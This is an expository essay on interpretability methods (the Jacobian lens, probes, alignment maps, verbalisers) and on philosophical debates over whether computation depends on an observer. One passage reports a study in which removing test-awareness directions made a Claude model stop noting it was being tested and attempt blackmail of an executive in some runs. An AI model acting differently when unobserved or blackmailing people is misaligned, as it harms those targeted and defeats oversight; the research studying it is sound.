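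They can't check every possible network, so they estimate equivalence from samples. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. Then they check whether a model's activations are closer to its own variant's or to the other model's, measuring closeness by how well a linear map turns one set of activations into the other. If each is closer about half the time, the activations don't distinguish the two models, and the score, which they call *congruity*, is close to 1. If the model's own variant is always closer, the score is 0.

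They tried this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four that sort the list and two that count, and generated 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, and was only 0.01 between sorting and counting. Earlier studies of the task with two names had found different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia models. On that task, average congruity was 0.13 between the two families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva don't know why.

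These scores fit the known differences between algorithms, but the method starts from a circuit, and Méloux and colleagues found that a network can have many. It also compares activations using linear maps, so two networks that store the same variables could look different if one stores them linearly and the other non-linearly. Whether two networks share an interpretation also depends on how much detail the interpretation includes. Sun and Toneva say that a definition of equivalence that ignores the level of detail leads to absurd results, so they fix that level before comparing networks.

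## Using the model's own later layers as the reader

In the tests so far, a researcher supplied the probe or map that read the activations. But the network's own later layers already read them, turning each activation into an output. If researchers tested what those layers respond to, instead of what a probe can predict, they might not have to choose a probe family.

### Harding's three criteria

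Harding (2023) turns this idea into a set of tests in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. Harding divides a network at some layer into an upstream part, which produces the activations, and a downstream part, which turns them into outputs. The activations represent a property if they meet three criteria, which Geiger, Harding and Icard also used later.

| Criterion | Test | Result that supports it |
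|---|---|---|
| Information: the activations carry information about the property | train a probe for the property | low error on new inputs |
| Use: the network uses that information for its task | make probes for the property less certain, but leave probes for other properties alone | the output gets worse in the expected way |
| Misrepresentation: an activation can be wrong about the property | take an input the network gets wrong and move the probes towards the true label | the output improves |

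The information criterion demands little by itself, since a powerful enough probe could find almost any property of a text in an injective network.

Suppose we want to test whether a model uses the number of the subject when it continues "the man with the children", and it gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If it uses that information, blurring it should move both probabilities towards 50%. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the intervention has damaged something other than the information about number. To illustrate a test for misrepresentation, Harding imagines a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher who suspects that it has treated "waltzes" as a verb. If the researcher is right, changing the activation until probes label the word a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

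Both interventions have to change the property as the downstream part decodes it, but nobody knows how the downstream part does this. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins, and counts an intervention only if it works on every successful probe that could plausibly resemble the downstream part. Harding suggests that these probes should be linear and no larger than necessary, but allows exceptions to both rules and leaves open exactly which probes qualify. The result still depends on the choice of probe family, but that choice should now reflect how the downstream part decodes the property.

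The test's result can depend on which probes qualify, as in the idealised Othello network, which stores the turn $s$ and "mine" $m$ but not their product, colour. If only linear probes qualify, no probe for colour succeeds, so a researcher can blur $m$ without having to preserve colour, and the test can show that the network uses $m$. If probes that multiply also qualify, the researcher must preserve colour too, and no intervention can blur $m$ while keeping both $s$ and $s \cdot m$ sharp.

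Harding expects milder conflicts of this kind because one activation carries information about many properties, so the requirement is only that predictions about the other properties stay roughly the same. To test this, researchers would train several probes for each property and compare the side effects with those of random changes of the same size. They can't control for every property, so the evidence comes in degrees. According to Harding, how much evidence we need before calling something a representation depends on what we want to explain, and whether an output counts as better or worse depends on the task the researcher has specified.

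### Decoding and use in the brain

Neuroscientists faced this problem before interpretability researchers did. They can often train a classifier to tell from recorded brain activity what a person is looking at. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein argued in 2019 that successful decoding does not show that the brain uses the information. The experimenter's classifier may pick up a difference in activity that no other part of the brain responds to.

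One reply is to allow only simple classifiers, usually linear ones, because a neuron that receives the activity could carry out the same calculation. This shows that a neuron could use the information, but not that any neuron does. A better reply is to test whether the classifier's output is related to behaviour, for instance whether people respond more slowly when the classifier's evidence is weak. Even this is a correlation, and a third process could cause both the weak evidence and the slow responses.

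Harding's tests go further because they change the activity itself, which is much easier in a network than in a brain. In one experiment of this kind, researchers replaced one concept inside a language model with another. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe it as an experiment that "remains a dream for neuroscientists".

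### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The experiment relies on a reader that researchers compute from the model's own layers. An older method, the *logit lens*, takes an activation from a middle layer, applies the usual normalisation, multiplies the result by the model's final matrix $W$ to score every token, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. It skips the layers in between, so it works only if the middle layer already uses roughly the same coordinates as the last one.

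In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) use their *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which replaces the skipped layers with an average of their effects.

1. Run the model on a prompt and pick an activation $h$ at some layer and position.
2. Work out how a tiny change in each entry of $h$ would change each entry of the last activation, at the same position and at every later one. The table of these rates of change is the Jacobian.
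3. Average the Jacobians over positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text, to get a single matrix $J$ for the layer.
4. To read any activation at that layer, compute $W\,\mathrm{norm}(Jh)$ and list the tokens with the highest scores.

The averaging is meant to separate what an activation generally makes the model likely to output, now or later, from its effect in one particular passage. Each row of $WJ$ is the direction for one token, and the method needs no labelled examples.

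*J-Space* (2026) compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" appears among the top tokens only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and is the top token from layer 22 to layer 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replace it.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested the *tuned lens*, which fits a map from each layer to the model's final prediction. On a question with the intermediate steps "color" and "Mars" and the answer "red", the J-lens gave all three in order, while the tuned lens gave "red" from about a third of the way through the model. Across six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the J-lens recovered the most steps and the tuned lens the fewest. However, the tuned lens was the best of the three at predicting the next token, and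 the J-lens was the worst. A fitted map can use anything that correlates with the answer, even before the model has computed the answer.

The J-lens also avoids part of the problem with bases. If we rewrite a layer's activations $h$ as $Sh$, for any invertible matrix $S$, and adjust the later layers to compensate, $S$ cancels as it did for a single weight matrix, so the J-lens gives every token the same score as before. The logit lens would compute $WSh$ instead of $Wh$, so its scores would generally change unless we rotated the whole stream and the final matrix together.

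But effects of opposite sign can cancel in an average. Suppose the idealised Othello network had to name a disc's colour, and its score for "black" was $s \cdot m$. A small change in $m$ changes that score at a rate of $s$, which is $+1$ when black is to move and $-1$ when white is. If both are equally common, the average rate is zero, and the same holds for changes in $s$. Like a linear probe, the J-lens would then fail to detect colour, although the later layers are about to compute it.

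### Swapping one word for another

A readable list of tokens doesn't show that the model uses them, so Gurnee and colleagues intervened on activations in Claude models. They chose two words, measured how much of each word's J-lens direction an activation contained, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" and "ant" changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

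The directions come from ordinary text, not from a search for swaps that succeed. The result is therefore better evidence than the same accuracy from a trained alignment map, which can combine unrelated directions to produce the effect it was trained for.

They also compared the J-lens with an ordinary probe. For each middle step, they built a probe direction by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept and subtracting the average for all concepts. They then split this direction into a weighted sum of at most 25 J-lens directions, which accounted for roughly 10–15% of its variance, and the remainder. On 90 questions, they swapped each part separately.

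| What they swapped | Share of answers that followed the swap |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| the part of the probe built from J-lens directions | 61% |
| the rest of the probe | 28% |
| the rest of the probe, with the concept's J-lens coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

Most of this probe direction therefore had little influence on the answer, and most of the influence it did have came through the J-lens directions. With only the probe, a researcher would have known that the concept was decodable, but not which part of the direction influenced the answer.

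(Unlike the J-lens scores, the results of these swaps and the shares of variance can change under a general linear map.)

Swapping the middle step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth. This is evidence against the worry that the direction for "spider" might already contain some of the direction for "8", so that swapping animals merely swaps answers. If it did, both swaps should work in the same layers. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the reanalysis of Othello-GPT, finds this argument persuasive in his part of the commentary. He reproduced the core results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, though the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts.

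### What the commentators doubted

Anthropic, where Gurnee and colleagues work, invited the commentary, so it isn't a random sample of opinion. But Nanda sees nothing "canonical" about the J-lens. He thinks that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens approximates it, with noise, false positives and gaps. A sparse autoencoder or a probe might also access the same memory.

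Nanda's strongest doubt concerns an experiment on whether Sonnet 4.5 behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. In a scenario that gives an AI the chance to blackmail an executive, Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Nanda points out that removing these directions also makes the model less likely to write the words. Because the model writes out its reasoning before it acts, the missing words could change its actions regardless of whether it had recognised the test. He still expects some real effect.

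Because every J-lens direction belongs to one token, the vocabulary also limits what researchers can find and affects how they count it. In the middle layers, about 25 directions are typically active at once. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that the method inflates this number, because several tokens can describe one object or scene. Later tests support their suspicion. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far appeared in the J-lens at any point in the list, and only one or two in any single layer. Concepts without their own token appear as word fragments, so "blackmail" appears only as "black".

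### Models that describe activations in words

A *verbaliser* is a model that describes an activation in phrases or sentences, so it can express concepts that don't have their own token. Researchers have built verbalisers by inserting an activation into a prompt that asks the model itself to explain it, by training a model to answer questions about activations, and by training a describer together with a second model that rebuilds the activation from the description.

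It is hard to tell which parts of a description came from the activation and which the verbaliser added. Nanda notes that when a model processes "Michael Jordan", it seems to look up facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago" before it needs them. A verbaliser that mentioned basketball would then be right, but it might have detected only the name and supplied the sport from its own training. In that case it would give the same description of a model that had stored no facts about Jordan. Checking descriptions against the truth can't separate these cases. It would help to compare the descriptions with those of a verbaliser given only the text, or to remove the information about basketball from the activation and see whether the description changes.

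Rebuilding the activation from its description is a partial safeguard, because a description unrelated to the activation should not help. But if the describer and the rebuilder train together, they can develop a private code. The describer might write "harbour" whenever some unrelated pattern is present, and the rebuilder could learn to read the word as that pattern. The rebuilt activation would then be accurate even though the description was false.

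Gurnee and colleagues try to prevent this with an *oracle lens*, which they built for Haiku 4.5. They first fix a direction for each of about 12,700 common words, using activations from just before the word appears in a passage. They then train a rebuilder on these directions to assign a direction to any phrase. They train the describer last, rewarding it when the rebuilder can reconstruct much of the activation from its phrases. The rebuilder no longer changes at that stage, so it can't learn new meanings from the describer.

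On average, the phrases accounted for 31% of the variance in the activations, after a rescaling that gives every direction equal variance. On the blackmail scenario, where the J-lens gave "black", the oracle lens gave "blackmail him by revealing". Just before the last line of a faulty program, it gave "TypeError: dictionary changed", the error the program would cause. The model's own continuations from that point contained only the next piece of code, so the phrases aren't merely predictions of the next words.

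It is less clear that each phrase is grounded in the activation. The score is for up to ten phrases together, so one of them could sound informative while contributing little. A describer that detected code deleting entries from a dictionary might also name the likely error from general knowledge of code, without reading it from the activation. The describer is a version of the model under study, but its additional training makes it a different reader from the layers that normally receive the activation.

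### Which later layers, and for which output

Even without a separate describer, how the later layers use a representation can depend on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language the prompt never named, and set several tasks for each. In a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often whatever the task. They then swapped it for "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted.

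Some later computations therefore depend on the direction for "Spanish", while others use the language of the passage without it. By Harding's criteria, this direction represents the language when the task is to name an author but, on this evidence, not when the task is to continue the text. The researchers could not have learned which tasks depended on the direction just by seeing the word in the J-lens.

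A model can also use information that the J-lens doesn't show. In text with lines of fixed width, a model has to keep track of a line's length to know where to break it. On eleven such passages, the J-lens showed almost no number words while the model continued the text and broke its lines in about the right places. Numbers appeared when the researchers asked how long a line was. In one passage, swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the model's answer from 46 to 65 but didn't change where it broke the line.

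The J-lens measures how an activation affects the words a model is disposed to say, averaged over ordinary text. This is a reasonable way to look for unspoken steps in a model's reasoning. A researcher who wanted to explain line breaks would need to measure the activation's effect on the newline token in passages with line breaks, and might well find different directions. Both methods use the network's own later layers as the reader, but they could lead to different conclusions about whether the same activation represents the length of the line.

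## The dispute over whether computation depends on an observer

Whether the later layers use an activation can depend on which output a researcher chooses to measure. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about the more general problem of whether a physical system computes anything in its own right, or only under a description that somebody has chosen.

### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam gave an extreme answer in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, claiming that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton" (quoted in Giunti 2017, *What is a physical realization*). An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, such as a rock. A *finite automaton* is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a rule that determines which state comes next.

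He was arguing against *functionalism*, the theory that to have a mind is to have the right functional organisation. In computational versions of the theory, this means running the right program. If a rock runs every program, these versions imply that it has a mind.

In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) sets out the construction for a machine that alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock that we watch from 12:00 to 12:07.

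1. Consider the rock's total physical state at each moment, in perfect detail. Putnam argues that it never repeats, because signals from some natural clock always reach the rock.
2. Group these total states by minute. Let $s_1$ contain every state the rock passes through in the first minute, $s_2$ every state in the second, and so on up to $s_7$. Since no state repeats, the groups don't overlap.
3. Combine the groups into two larger ones. The rock is in $a$ if it is in $s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ or $s_7$, and in $b$ if it is in $s_2$, $s_4$ or $s_6$.
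4. Let $a$ stand for A and $b$ for B.

The rock now goes through the machine's states in the right order. A different grouping gives a different machine, such as one that cycles through three states:

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rock | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | $s_4$ | $s_5$ | $s_6$ | $s_7$ |
| two-state machine | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| three-state machine | A | B | C | A | B | C | A |

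Putnam also wanted to show that each state causes the next. He argued that someone who knew the rock's state, the laws of nature and all outside influences on the rock could predict what it would do in the following minutes.

### Searle's wall

John Searle reached a similar conclusion with a much less detailed argument, in a 1990 address and again in a 1992 book. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle separates the title question from whether the mind is a program and whether a computer could simulate a brain. *Searles Revised Argument Were not in Syntax anymore* reproduces a numbered version of his argument, which starts from the textbook definition of computation as the manipulation of symbols. Another premise is that no physical feature makes something a symbol, or makes two things the same symbol. Searle concludes that people assign computations to physical systems rather than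 discover them there.

John Searle's better-known Chinese Room argument was that following rules for symbols doesn't amount to understanding what they mean. His later argument, as he put it in The New York Review of Books, was that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". He thought even the wall behind him might be running the word processor WordStar under the right interpretation.

The claim about the wall needs more support than the claim about symbols. One machine can store a 1 as a voltage and another as a hole in a card, so very different objects can run the same program. The first premise of Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Searle's Argument* states the further step, that if many kinds of object can run a program, any object can. That doesn't follow. Locks can be made of brass or steel, but most lumps of brass aren't locks. To get from the claim about symbols to the claim about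 the wall, Searle needs something like Putnam's construction.

### What would have happened otherwise

Some critics object that Putnam's groups of states are unnatural. Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection, because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it. He objects instead that the groups cover only the states the rock actually went through.

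If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered states that have no label. Putnam's all-knowing observer avoids this problem only by using the outside influences during the next minute as well as the current one. According to Chalmers, that is no more interesting than fixing the rock's next state and then noting that it is fixed. The machine may also have states that it doesn't reach on this run. If its rules take C to D and D to C, for example, nothing in the rock corresponds to those transitions. Putnam has matched only one *trace* of the machine, the sequence of states on a single run, and not all of its rules.

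These gaps are easy to fill. Suppose the rock contains a *clock*, a part that goes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a *dial*, a part that stays wherever someone sets it. Let the clock's states stand for A, B, A, B and so on when the dial is at 1, and for C, D, C, D and so on when it is at 2. Every rule of the machine then holds, including the rules for states it never reaches. Chalmers proves that any system with a dial and a clock that never runs out of states implements every automaton that takes no input. He thinks this shows only that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, since each of their states has just one possible successor.

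A rock's states cannot always be mapped onto those of a machine that takes inputs. Suppose a machine receives a 0 or a 1 every minute and is in state A when it has received an even number of 1s and in state B when the number is odd. A tap on the rock counts as 1 and no tap as 0. If taps leave no trace, the rock goes from $s_1$ to $s_2$ either way. But the machine starts in A, so it should stay there after a 0 and move to B after a 1. Since $s_2$ can stand for only one of these states, the mapping is wrong for one of the inputs.

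Putnam accepted that his result doesn't extend to machines with inputs and outputs, but claimed more narrowly that a system implements every automaton with the same input-output behavior. Chalmers replies that Putnam's construction doesn't show this either, but that a small addition fixes it. The system needs an *input memory*, a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs.

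Suppose the rock's state records whether we tapped it in each minute, with 1 for a tap and 0 for no tap. After two minutes the record is 00, 01, 10 or 11. We let 00 and 11 stand for A, and 01 and 10 for B. Every transition is now correct, including those for taps we could have made but didn't. But the rock only stores the list of taps, and we worked out whether the number of 1s was even or odd when we assigned the labels.

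In a more striking case from Chalmers, one device outputs 0 whatever its input, while another exhaustively checks whether a number is prime and then outputs 0 whatever the result. If we add an input memory and a dial to the first device, it also implements the second one's computation. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but sees no way to avoid it for automata whose states have no parts.

He therefore uses *combinatorial state automata*, whose states have several parts. A rule specifies how each part depends on the inputs and the other parts. To implement one of these automata, a system must have a separate physical region for each part, and the rules must hold for every combination of values.

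Input memories no longer suffice, because if each region records only its own inputs, its next state can't depend on what is in the other regions, as the rules generally require. Each region would have to record the contents of all the others. With three regions, the system would triple in size at every step and be about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times larger after 100 steps. No realistic system could do this, so a rock doesn't implement a complex automaton of this kind. Chalmers thinks that even a system that large would not really be running the program, and that his definition needs a further condition to exclude it. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition but leaves the details open.

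In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argues only that every open system goes through the trace of any given automaton over a finite period. Whether this is a problem for functionalists depends on whether unused transitions matter to a mind. Chalmers mentions Tim Maudlin's related worry that blocking a currently idle connection could hardly remove someone's experience. The worry has little force for claims about neural networks, because researchers want to know what a network would do with other inputs and can run it to find out.

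### How alignment maps get past the reply

Geiger and colleagues use Chalmers's idea in their account of causal abstraction, treating the parts of his automaton as the variables of an algorithm. The theorem on alignment maps, under which every algorithm that solves a task fits every network that solves it, therefore seems to bring back Putnam's problem. But the fit must hold for all inputs and also for swaps of internal values that no ordinary input produces, and a rock fails that kind of test.

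The network passes because its activations act as a version of Chalmers's input memory, which has a different state for every sequence of inputs. The theorem assumes that no two inputs share an activation, so a map can be used to identify the input from its activation and calculate what the algorithm's variables should be.

Chalmers's requirement of separate regions would rule this out, but an alignment map doesn't have to meet it, because each of the map's coordinates can depend on the whole activation. Chalmers showed in 1996 that if each part's value can be an arbitrary function of the system's total state, the requirement about parts adds nothing. Any system that implements the machine as a list of unstructured states then also implements it as a machine with parts.

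The theorem also avoids the explosion in size, because its proof treats coordinates as real numbers, and a single real number can hold unlimited information. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the proof describes an idealised network. This is only slightly reassuring, because Sutter and colleagues trained maps of ordinary size that fitted the wrong algorithm almost perfectly.

| Argument | What the system has to do | What the labels or map may do | Where it falls short |
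|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam's rock | never repeat a total state during the run | group any states together | covers only one run |
| clock and dial | go reliably through an endless sequence; have enough dial settings | group any states together | ignores inputs |
| input memory and dial | enter a different state for every input sequence; give the right outputs | group any states together | treats states as having no parts |
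| regions that record each other | grow at every step | group the states of each region | no realistic system can grow like this |
| alignment maps | give every input its own activation in each layer; be able to produce each answer from each layer; have a coordinate for each variable and one to spare; solve the task | use any invertible function of the whole activation | variables need not occupy separate parts |

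(The alignment-map theorem also assumes that someone could number the possible inputs, and covers only swaps of values that some input produces.)

One possible response, a rule requiring separate regions (for a network, separate neurons or coordinates), is too strict for some networks. On the equality task, researchers found the algorithm's variables only after rotating the activations. A transformer's residual stream can also be rotated without changing the model's outputs, so there is no special reason to treat its coordinates as the parts. Chalmers suspected that his rule was too strict even for ordinary computers, since virtual memory, for example, can move a program's variable from one physical location to another.

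The rule also doesn't leave a single explanation, because even tiny networks contain many that assign variables to particular neurons. This fits Chalmers's view that computational descriptions are observer-relative in a weak sense, because most systems implement several automata and we choose which one to talk about. He holds that whether a system implements the one we choose is still an objective matter, and that the choice would become empty only if every system implemented every automaton. Unrestricted alignment maps come close to this, because they leave a choice among all the algorithms that solve the network's task.

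### Lerchner's mapmaker

The dispute has returned in the debate over whether AI systems could be conscious. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) argues that no system can become conscious by running a program, however complex. In his view, a computation exists only when a living agent with experiences, which he calls a *mapmaker*, sorts continuous physical states into a finite set of symbols. He concludes that computation depends on consciousness and so can't produce it.

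Lerchner distinguishes this sorting from what a device does by itself. A transistor can settle at five volts on its own, but it takes a mapmaker to treat a range of voltages as the symbol 1. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical event, but it doesn't affect the computation if the mapmaker has assigned both voltages to the same symbol. Lerchner also imagines a device that steps through a sequence of voltages. Depending on the key used to interpret it, the same sequence could be a melody, the melody played backwards or a stream of stock prices.

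He applies the argument to neural networks. Computers store activations as floating-point numbers, which he counts as symbols from a finite alphabet, even though activations may look continuous. He writes that even on analog hardware, calling a physical state a "hidden state" requires a mapmaker. If he is right, activation values depend on an observer even before a researcher trains a probe on them.

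The melody is a weak example, because it involves a single sequence of states, like Putnam's rock. A better one is a logic gate whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high:

| First input | Second input | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
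| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

A device that outputs a high voltage only when both its inputs are high is an "and" gate if high means 1 and an "or" gate if high means 0. Both readings match the device's output for every input, so Chalmers's requirement doesn't exclude either. Lerchner seems correct that nothing in the voltages makes one reading the true one.

But people who disagree about the name of the gate will agree about what it does. Lerchner himself says that the physical state alone determines how the machine evolves, so anyone who sets both inputs high should expect a high output.

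### Labels, partitions and grain

Ma and Kanai (2026) base their reply on this in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, which is also about consciousness. They want to show that arguments like Lerchner's don't rule out a computational account of consciousness if it relies on the system's own causal organisation. They don't claim that any particular system is conscious, or that the right kind of organisation would be enough. A small network that settles into stored patterns meets their criteria in a minimal sense, but they don't consider it a plausible candidate for consciousness.

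Their point about observers doesn't depend on that aim. They separate three choices that people make in describing a system.

- *Labels* are names for its states, such as 1 for a high voltage. Ma and Kanai concede that these depend entirely on an observer.
- A *partition* covers where the system begins and ends, which variables describe it (single neurons or whole populations, for instance) and which interventions count.
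- The *grain* is how finely the description specifies the system's states, for instance whether it keeps several similar states apart or treats them as one.

Renaming a system's states leaves every prediction the same, so a label can't be wrong about the system, but a partition or a grain can be wrong because it can lead to predictions of effects that interventions then fail to produce. For example, if a circuit's states at 2.0 and 2.1 volts are grouped together, calling the group "1" is a convention, but the grouping reflects how the device works if the next part of the circuit responds to both voltages in the same way. Critics say Lerchner's argument treats both kinds of choice as equally arbitrary.

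Ma and Kanai hold that once someone has fixed the partition, the system's responses to interventions can determine the right grain, or resolution. One measure they mention is *effective information*, roughly how much we learn about a system's next state from knowing the state we set it to.

Suppose a system has four states. Each of the first three is equally likely to lead to any of those three, and the fourth never changes. If we set the system to each state equally often, its next state has an entropy of 2 bits. Knowing which state we set reduces this to $\tfrac34 \log_2 3 \approx 1.19$ bits, so we learn about 0.81 bits about the next state. If we instead treat the first three states as one and set the system to each of the two resulting states equally often, the state we set determines the next one, so we learn 1 bit. By this measure, the coarser description is better, and renaming the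 states would not change that.

The result still depends on a convention about how often we set each state. The coarser description scored higher because we set the combined state half the time, whereas its three members had made up three quarters of the interventions before. If we keep the original proportions, both descriptions give 0.81 bits. Ma and Kanai acknowledge that someone has to choose the measure and that different measures can favour different grains. They regard this as a theoretical choice that evidence can inform.

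Partitions are a harder problem for them. They admit that nothing inside a system selects its partition, and they rely on experiments to expose bad ones. An alignment map is part of a partition, because it determines both the variables and the interventions on them. The theorem shows that with a flexible enough map, a partition for the wrong algorithm can correctly predict the results of all its own interventions. So experiments can expose bad partitions only if something limits the maps, or if researchers fit the maps on some cases and test them on others, as Geiger and colleagues propose.

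Their criterion that a real property of a system must survive relabelling has a similar gap. They count reordering and renaming variables as relabelling, and compare it to moving the axes under a triangle, which leaves its angles unchanged. But stretching the axes, unlike rotating them, can change the angles. In a transformer, the property "some coordinate is large on almost every token" survives reordering but not rotation. Whether it is a fact about the network's organisation or only about its description therefore depends on which changes count as relabelling.

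### Where the earlier findings fall

In an example from Ma and Kanai, observers interpret a hidden activation in different ways, but its effect on later activations stays the same. Many findings about network internals can likewise be sorted by whether they describe an interpretation of an activation or its effect on later ones.

| Finding | Main choice | Why |
|---|---|---|
| a neuron in an XOR network holds "both" or "not both" | label | the two names swap 0 and 1, and all predictions stay the same |
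| a neuron in an XOR network computes "not both" or "neither" | partition | different thresholds group its activations differently, and a swap could decide between them |
| Othello-GPT's board is linear in "mine" and "yours" but not in black and white | partition | the two descriptions use different variables, and changing only the stored turn would separate them |
| one coordinate is large on almost every token | partition | a rotated copy of the network has the same outputs without it |
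| a network implements a particular algorithm | partition | the alignment map determines the variables and the interventions |
| Sonnet 4.5 uses its "Spanish" direction to name an author but not to continue a text | partition | the researcher decides which output counts |
| base64 text has one feature or three | grain | the answer changes with the width of the dictionary |
| two networks share an interpretation | grain | the answer depends on how detailed the interpretation is |

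Very few findings depend only on labels. Even the description of a sparse autoencoder's latent usually implies a prediction that can be wrong. For example, saying that a latent responds to country names in court citations implies which passages will activate it. So Searle's and Lerchner's strongest point, that nothing in physics makes a voltage a 1, affects little of what interpretability researchers report.

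The entries for grain don't fit Ma and Kanai's account very well. Ma and Kanai want the system's responses to interventions to determine the resolution, but researchers choose a sparse autoencoder's width, and Leask and colleagues considered that choice subjective. A measure based on interventions might favour one width over another, but it would depend on conventions of its own, like the weights in the example with four states.

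Decodability is harder to classify, because a probe's accuracy doesn't show how the network responds to a change. Like a partition, the choice of probe family limits which variables can be found. Ma and Kanai's second criterion requires organisation that appears under intervention, so by their standard a successful probe alone would not establish anything about the network's computation.

Most of the findings therefore depend on partitions, which observers choose and evidence can sometimes correct. Once researchers specify the variables and the intervention, the result is an ordinary experimental fact. Adding the "mine" direction to Othello-GPT's activations changes its predicted moves, whatever we call the direction. It is harder to show that the variables are the right ones. The carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B looked right in the swaps that its map was trained for, but further checks, such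 as deleting its plane, counted against it.

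## Whether findings are knowledge of the model or facts about it

If researchers choose the variables, their results might be facts about the network or only records of what the researchers know. A passenger walking forward through a train may move at 5 km/h relative to the carriage and 105 km/h relative to the track. Both speeds are *relative facts*, which depend on what they are measured against but not on what the passenger knows. A claim about someone's knowledge, such as the probability that a face-down card is an ace, changes when that person learns more. The probability is 1 in 13 before they look at the card and 0 or 1 afterwards.

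In 2022, linear probes trained to classify the squares of Othello-GPT's board as black or white had poor accuracy. That result is relative to a probe family, a set of labels and a set of positions, and it is still true. But the conclusion that the representation was essentially nonlinear also assumed that linear probes would fail with labels nobody had tried, and it was shown to be wrong when another team tried some.

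Physicists draw a similar contrast over the *quantum state*, which they use to calculate the probabilities of measurement results. In Carlo Rovelli's relational quantum mechanics, any physical system, even an atom, can be the observer, and its past interactions with a second system determine the one correct state of the second system relative to the first. *FAQBism* (2018) compares this to Newtonian physics, where one body always has a velocity relative to another. In QBism, the state is instead an agent's "catalogue of beliefs" (*Epistemic-Pragmatist Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, 2022). Both interpretations hold that measurement outcomes are relative to an observer. But for QBists, two agents with the same data can assign very different states because they started from different beliefs, and neither state is objectively correct (Pienaar, *QBism and Relational Quantum Mechanics compared*,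 2021).

The analogy with physics fails because analysts of a neural network lack a short, usable description of it rather than data. Two analysts can share every weight and activation, repeat each other's experiments and get the same numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call interpretability a strange science because its observations are exact but researchers still don't understand what they observe. They connect understanding with compression. We understand a phenomenon when we have a short explanation from which we could reproduce the data or predict more of it. The explanation must also be usable, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

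An analyst who has all of a model's weights is like someone who has all the digits of a 300-digit number but doesn't know whether it is prime. No data are missing, and the answer was a fact before anyone worked it out. When an analyst says that Llama 3.1 8B probably doesn't store a carry variable, "probably" describes the analyst's confidence, which another experiment could change. But philosophers and researchers disagree about whether every question about what a network represents has a definite answer, as the question of whether a number is prime does.

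### One true set of features

The most ambitious view is that a trained network has a single correct description, which researchers may or may not find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a good argument for something close to it. A network that does well on inputs it wasn't trained on must have learned some regularity in its training data, and that regularity is in the weights whether or not anyone looks for it. They argue that each network has only one *ur-explanation*, their term for the ideal account of how its internal computations produce its outputs.

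On this view, an explanation can be wrong even if it predicts every output. Two programs may both sort lists correctly, one by swapping neighbouring entries and the other by merging sorted halves. Someone who says the second program swaps neighbouring entries is wrong about how it works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore require the intermediate steps of an explanation to match those of the network.

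The network's own arithmetic matches its activations perfectly, but it is far too long to be an explanation. A shorter description has to be translated before we can compare it with a list of activations, and a flexible enough translation can make the wrong algorithm match.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and purposes. Someone who needs a safety guarantee will want more precision than someone who only wants to nudge the model's behaviour. They point out that even a sparse autoencoder, which needs no labelled examples, relies on the assumption that features are sparse and linear. A network can perform one computation that has several good explanations. But then it is less clear that the network has one list of features, because researchers divide a computation into features in order to explain it.

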